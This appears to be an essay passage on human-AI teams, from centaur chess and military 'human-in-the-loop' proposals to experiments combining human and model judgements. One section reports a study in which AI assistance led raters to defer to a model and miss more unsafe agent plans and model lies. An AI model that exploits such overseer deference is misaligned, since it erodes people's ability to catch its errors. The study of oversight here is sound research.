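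Draw rates in faster chess are similarly hard to interpret. Krakowski and colleagues found that 39% of conventional games ended in a draw, compared with 54% of centaur games and 77% of engine games. Centaurs may have drawn less often than engines because humans found ways to win, or because they made more mistakes. The dates also affect the comparison, because the centaur tournaments started in 2005, while the engine tournaments in the sample all took place between 2014 and 2016, when engines were much stronger.

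### Can the human make the team worse?

Kasparov was still confident in 2017 that a centaur with a suitable operator could beat the best machines. In principle, it should at least do no worse than the engine alone. A human who always plays the engine's move will play exactly as well as the engine, and a sensible player would choose a different move only when it helps.

The argument is correct about the best policy a human could follow, but actual players may not follow it. They have to know when they are right. Suppose that a good departure from the engine's choice gains *g* points on average, a bad one loses *l*, and the human is right in a share *r* of cases. Departing helps on average only if

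*r > l / (g + l)*.

If a good departure from the engine's move gains as much as a bad one loses, the human has to be right more than half the time for overruling the engine to help. In a position that is drawn with accurate play, though, the human usually has little to gain and half a point to lose. If a bad departure loses four times what a good one gains, the human has to be right more than 80% of the time. Better engines make this harder because they leave fewer errors to correct and exploit the human's errors more reliably. Even a player who never overrules the engine can lose time or click on the wrong square.

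In *What Counts as Strategic Reasoning*, a survey of recent chess research, Ciancarini and Pareschi (2026) describe human intervention under these conditions as an "asymmetric error channel". By their measure, synergy can be negative, which here would mean that the human made the team worse than the machine alone. They argue that the boundary between tasks with and without synergy moves as engines improve. A contribution that once helped, such as strategic judgement about the next move, can become redundant or harmful. People may still contribute at another level, such as by selecting and tuning the engines.

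This account fits the history better than either "centaurs win" or "humans are useless". It matches the sequence from 2005 to the drawn finals, and roughly the order Licklider forecast. There is less evidence for its claim about new human roles. For that claim, Ciancarini and Pareschi rely on Krakowski and colleagues, who compared centaurs with each other rather than with engines, and whose data end in 2017, before neural networks became standard in the leading engines.

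Direct measurements are scarce. Only seven of the survey's 84 studies, published from 2023 onwards, evaluated synergy or complementarity between humans and AI. A human now probably adds little or nothing to a top engine's choice of moves, because the advantage was already small in 2014 and engines have improved so much since. It is less certain whether a careful human does any harm. Settling this would require games in which both sides had the same engine, hardware and opening book, but only one had a human. The games would have to start from unbalanced positions so that wins were possible.

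## Proposals to keep humans in the loop, and how such teams perform

Centaurs had only a small lead over engines by 2014, but in 2015 Robert Work, then US Deputy Secretary of Defense, was citing freestyle chess as a model for warfare. He was promoting the "Third Offset Strategy", a plan to use AI and autonomous systems to keep a military advantage over Russia and China. That November, according to the transcript of the Department of Defense's *Reagan Defense Forum*, he told an audience that the two amateurs' win in 2005 was a bigger deal than Deep Blue's victory. He wanted machines to help people "make better decisions faster", and his best example was the F-35 fighter, whose computer analyses sensor data and displays it inside the pilot's helmet.

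The borrowing from chess is explicit here, but the lesson became stronger as people repeated it. *Work Details the Future of War at Army Defense College* reports that Work credited the economist Tyler Cowen's book *Average Is Over* for the claim that a person with a machine always beats a machine. But engines had already won 13 of the 96 games that Nickel counted in 2014. GCN (2015) quotes Jason Matheny, who ran the US intelligence agencies' research arm, on the popular theory that a mediocre player with a mediocre computer can beat any grandmaster and any top machine. That theory omits the better process that Kasparov had credited for the amateurs' win.

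The link to Licklider is weaker. In *Remarks by Defense Deputy Secretary Robert Work* (December 2015), Work predicted new levels of "man-machine symbiosis on the battlefield". This is almost the title of Licklider's paper, but that does not show that Work took the idea from him.

Work's plan had five components: learning machines, machines that help people decide, wearable aids for soldiers, joint operations by crewed and uncrewed vehicles, and autonomous weapons. The chess example bears mainly on the second. Where events move too fast for people, as in cyber defence, he wanted machines to act alone, and he noted that Israel's Iron Dome already selects which incoming missiles to ignore. He also held that only humans should decide when to use lethal force, a moral position that chess results can't support or undermine. His better argument for human judgement was that automated systems rely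 on old data while an enemy keeps changing strategy. People complement machines in this way only while machines handle unfamiliar situations worse than people do.

### Three periods

Some writers on AI strategy have since generalized the history of chess and Go into three periods. In the human period, people clearly outperform AI. In the "cyborg period", people and AI are roughly comparable but have different strengths, so a team beats either alone. In the AI period, AI has overtaken people, and the human contribution is negligible or negative. Fields make these transitions at different times, and some may skip the middle period or never reach the last.

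The case for concentrating on the cyborg period is that human-AI teams can do more during it than people could before, while people still have some control over what happens next. Many important decisions about deploying AI would probably be made in this period, and afterwards it might be too late to change course. People could prepare by practising in fields where automation is already advanced, and by learning where particular systems fail. It would also help if some fields made the transition before others, for example if AI improved cooperation between governments before it improved weapons. The cyborg period, the middle one in the scheme, resembles Licklider's interim, but the scheme's own examples come from games.

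By 2018, some people already read the same games less hopefully. They argued that the centaur era had lasted barely a decade in chess and perhaps a year in Go, and that engines were obviously going to keep improving. They thought it irresponsible to use centaurs to reassure people about jobs, because the human partner would soon be a liability. Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, has applied the precedent to programming. Slashdot's *Anthropic's CEO Says AI and Software Engineers Are in 'Centaur Phase'* reports his view that people and AI together currently write better software than either alone, but that this phase may be "very brief".

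One objection to generalising from chess is that it has fixed rules, no hidden information and a clear winner, whereas most work has none of these. Sceptics reply that promoters of centaurs generalised from chess when it suited them. The complaint about inconsistency is fair, but it doesn't make chess a better guide. Clear results let an engine learn from millions of games against itself, and progress may be slower where feedback takes years or people disagree about the goal. Chess shows that a cyborg period can end, but finding out whether it has ended in another field requires comparing teams there with machines working alone.

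### Knowing whose answer to take

A weaker partner can still help if it is sometimes right when the stronger one is wrong, but only if someone can tell when. Suppose that a person and a model answer the same questions. Let *Ω* be the share on which only the person is right, and *R* the share on which only the model is right. Someone who always picked the right answer when either partner had it would beat the model by *Ω* and the person by *R*, so the gain over the better partner is

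*min(Ω, R)*.

This is the most that selection can achieve. A selector who cannot tell which partner is right in each case may gain nothing, or do worse than the better partner alone.

Shoresh and Loewenstein (2025), in *Modeling the Centaur*, isolated this problem with a simulated chess team. One member was Maia, a program trained only on human games to play like a strong amateur. The other was Leela, an engine that had learned entirely by playing itself. When they agreed on a move, the team played it. When they disagreed, a "manager" chose between their two moves. Each version of the team played 1,000 games against the engine Stockfish, starting from 500 different openings. In the most even pairing, the scores, with a draw counting as half, were:

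| Player or manager | Score |
|---|---|
| Leela alone | 35% |
| Maia alone | 40% |
| Team managed by a strong engine, shallow search | 48% |
| Team managed by the same engine, best result | 50% |
| Team managed by a trained network | 54% |
| Team managed by an "oracle" | 80% |

The strong engine achieved synergy, but searching more deeply hardly helped it. At its deepest setting, it would have scored 94% playing for itself. Shoresh and Loewenstein attribute this to the engine evaluating each move as if it would play the rest of the game, when Maia and Leela had to continue. A brilliant move is a poor choice if the team cannot follow it up. KQED's *The Problem with Having a Superhuman Teammate (with Jon Kleinberg)*, an interview with one of Maia's creators, raises the same worry about capable AI partners that leave people with tasks they cannot finish.

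The trained network did better although it saw only the position, not the proposed moves. It had learned from game results which partner to choose in which kinds of position. It still needed some knowledge of chess, since it gave more weight to pieces under attack, but no single familiar concept, such as pawn structure, explained its choices. A human in a centaur team would have had trouble writing the network's method down as a rule.

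Shoresh and Loewenstein then paired Maia with successively stronger versions of Leela. Both kinds of manager still achieved synergy in the first of these teams, but neither did in the two more unequal ones. The oracle continued to gain by using Maia sparingly, which suggests the weaker partner's value lay in a few important decisions that were hard to identify. The oracle could simulate the opponent's replies, so its scores overstate what any real selector could do. Maia is also only a stand-in for a person, and real centaurs could investigate a position instead of choosing between two moves.

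### Teams outside chess

The 2024 meta-analysis by Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone combined 106 experiments from 2020 to 2023. On average, human-AI teams showed augmentation, doing better than people alone, but not synergy, because they did worse than the better of the two partners. Teams tended to gain where people were better than the AI, as with the bird pictures in Cabrera's experiment, and to lose where the AI was better, as with the hotel reviews. They also did worse at making decisions than at creating content. The AI systems in these experiments are now several generations old, but if the pattern holds, teams should gain less often as machines become the stronger partner in more tasks.

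Human-AI teams can outperform both humans and AI working alone. In *AI Agents for Inventory Control* (Baek, Fu and colleagues, 2026), 69 people played a game in which they ordered stock for a shop. When participants saw a language model's recommendation and reasoning before placing each order, they earned a normalised profit of 0.534, about 10% more than the 0.484 average for the better of the human-only and AI-only benchmarks. Their advantage came partly from noticing things the model missed. In one game, some deliveries never arrived, but a standard ordering formula still counted them as stock in transit. The model sometimes followed the formula, while participants ordered more.

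The "human-only" participants also had recommendations from that formula, so they were not an unaided benchmark. The experiment covered only three products, and the average benefit to an individual was clearly positive for just one of them. When the model placed the orders and participants only gave it guidance every four periods, profit fell to 0.464, no better than the model achieved alone.

A forecasting tournament had the opposite result. In *The Strategic Foresight of LLMs*, Csaszar, Peterson and Wilde (2026) asked people and language models to rank 30 technology projects on the crowdfunding site Kickstarter by how much money they would raise, while the campaigns were still running. They scored each forecast by its correlation with the final ranking, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relation. The best human, an investor with an MBA, scored 0.45, and the best model scored 0.74.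 Combining their rankings gave 0.67, so adding the human's forecast made the model's worse.

The two rankings were combined mechanically, after both were finished. Averaging a good ranking with a much weaker one usually makes the good one worse, and nobody tried to work out which of the investor's judgements to keep. Csaszar and colleagues accept that people and models might do better if they worked together during the forecast. They suggest that people may contribute more before and after the prediction, by framing the question and acting on the answer.

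A machine that performs a task well is not necessarily a good assistant. In *CentaurBench*, Nagaraj (2026) had several models do seven realistic work tasks and also write guidance on them for a weaker model. On five of the seven tasks, the model that performed best was not the one that helped most. On three, the weaker model did best with no guidance. People may use advice differently than a model does, but the result is a reason to test how well a model assists separately from how well it performs.

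### People overseeing AI

These questions matter most where the human's job is to catch the machine's mistakes. For *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (October 2026), Shi, Christ and colleagues collected 35,613 judgements on 3,957 items from 416 paid online raters. The tasks included spotting unsafe plans by AI agents, detecting lies by models and checking facts. Three raters answered each item, and the most common answer counted as the committee's.

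Without assistance, the human committees were right on 62.5% of items and Anthropic's model Sonnet on 65.3%. Only the humans were right on 12.7% of items, and only the model on 15.5%. Always choosing the correct answer when either had it would have raised accuracy to 78.0% (65.3 + 12.7). Human and model errors had a correlation of 0.41, compared with 0.60 between the errors of Sonnet and Google's Gemini. People therefore complemented the models better than another model did, and adding a second AI would not simply replace the human check.

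Shi and colleagues tried two kinds of assistance. In one, Sonnet gave raters up to three candidate answers with reasons, in random order. In the other, Gemini split the question into smaller ones and filled in the answers it was confident about. Overall accuracy barely moved, to 61.7% and 64.5%, but this hid a large change in which items people got right:

| Assistance | Human accuracy where the model was wrong | Change where the model was right |
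|---|---|---|
| Candidate answers (Sonnet) | 36.7% → 20.6% | +7.3 points |
| Smaller questions (Gemini) | 36.2% → 21.8% | +11.5 points |

Sonnet was wrong on roughly 1,370 items. Unaided committees got about 500 of these right, while committees that saw its candidate answers got about 280. The assistance made people agree with the model more, which helps when the model is right but defeats the purpose of a second opinion. Choosing the correct answer whenever either Sonnet or the committee had it could have added 12.7 points to Sonnet's accuracy with unaided committees, but only about 7 with assisted ones. In one dataset, unaided committees recognised 89.7% of the unsafe plans, while assisted committees recognised 81.2% or 84.9%.

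Offering alternatives did not prevent this. On the lie-detection items where Sonnet's preferred answer was wrong but another candidate was correct, raters who chose one of the candidates picked the correct one only 11% of the time. They could not see which answer Sonnet preferred, so they may have found its reasons persuasive or made the same mistake independently. The comparison is observational, and other differences between the groups may explain part of the drop. Each method also used a different model, so the results don't separate the effects of method and model.

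Automatic selection did no better. On the 28.2% of items where exactly one side was right, always trusting Sonnet gives the right answer 55% of the time, so a useful selector has to beat 55%. Shi and colleagues tested 260 combinations of datasets, confidence measures and human-model pairs. Even when the best selection rule for each was chosen with hindsight, the average result was 0.3 points below the better single source. The main difficulty was that confidence only weakly predicts correctness. Given one right and one wrong answer, Sonnet's stated confidence would rank the right one higher about 73% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Agreement among the human raters was a weaker signal, at 64%.

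Shi and colleagues kept only tasks on which a screening model scored below 70%, and rejected many others because models were already close to perfect, so the 12.7% does not estimate how often people could correct AI in general. This selection was sensible for studying how to combine judgements, but it favours finding cases where humans can help. On the other hand, the raters were not specialists, and experts with more time might catch more errors. The drop under assistance is probably the more important result, because giving overseers AI help is a natural response when outputs become too long or difficult to check. Shi and colleagues cite earlier work by Jain and colleagues, in which raters relied on AI more appropriately when they saw search results and evidence but not the model's verdict.

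### Mathematics in 2026

Mathematics can partly avoid the selection problem, because a computer can check a formal proof line by line. In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis found with the company's model Claude, Understanding AI reported (*An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, November 2026). The proof is written in Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs, and the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it the next day (*Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*, November 2026). Alpöge describes guiding the approach until "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line" (quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz, *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, November 2026). A month earlier, a Claude model had found the core of a new algorithm for 3-SAT, a central problem in logic, with no human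 input, according to Anthropic (*A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT*, October 2026). The algorithm refutes the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which held that 3-SAT needs exponential time.

Neither case compares a team with a machine alone on the same problem, so they do not show how much Alpöge's guidance added. The 3-SAT result does show that a machine can find the central idea without human help, and the Lean check means nobody has to take the Riemann proof on trust. People still have to check that the formal statement means what they intended. Few other fields have such a checker, and nobody can run one on a business forecast or a judgement about whether a model is lying.

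### Reasons that do not depend on accuracy

There may be reasons to keep a human in the loop even if they no longer make the decisions more accurate. In *Epistemology Gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions*, Ferrario, Facchini and Durán (2026) point out that accuracy is only one of several aims, alongside fairness, legal compliance and accountability. A team can outperform both its members and still treat some groups worse or make it unclear who is responsible. It can also still perform poorly if both members were very poor to begin with.

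Licklider and Engelbart both kept goal-setting as a human role, though Licklider did so only for "the early years". People can set goals without any skill at the task, just as a client can commission a bridge without being an engineer. But the client needs some way to tell whether the bridge serves its purpose, and usually relies on inspectors or on the record of earlier bridges. Likewise, a person who cannot judge a machine's output and has no independent check can state a goal but cannot tell whether the machine is pursuing it.

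Accountability has a similar weakness. An organisation can always name someone as responsible, but blaming a person who had no means of spotting the error is unfair and will not prevent the next one. It makes more sense to hold people responsible for the decision to use the system. Ferrario and colleagues offer support for this approach. Nobody can measure synergy when a decision is made, because that requires knowing the right answer, but a team's past results can be evidence that its process is reliable. This works only if someone later learned the right answers in past cases and the system has not changed too much since. It also requires people who can evaluate the record, which is a reason to preserve the training that Engelbart counted as part of the system.

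Of the reasons for keeping humans in the loop, legitimacy depends least on expertise. Voters may decide a question even if they are not the best judges of it, because the decision is theirs to make, and Work's rule about lethal force seems to rest partly on a similar idea. This reason would hold even if machines were better at every task. But it justifies giving people real authority, including enough time and independent information to refuse. An officer who has a few seconds to approve a target and knows only what the machine displays satisfies the rule that a human decides, but in practice may be closer to a part of what Licklider called a "humanly extended machine".
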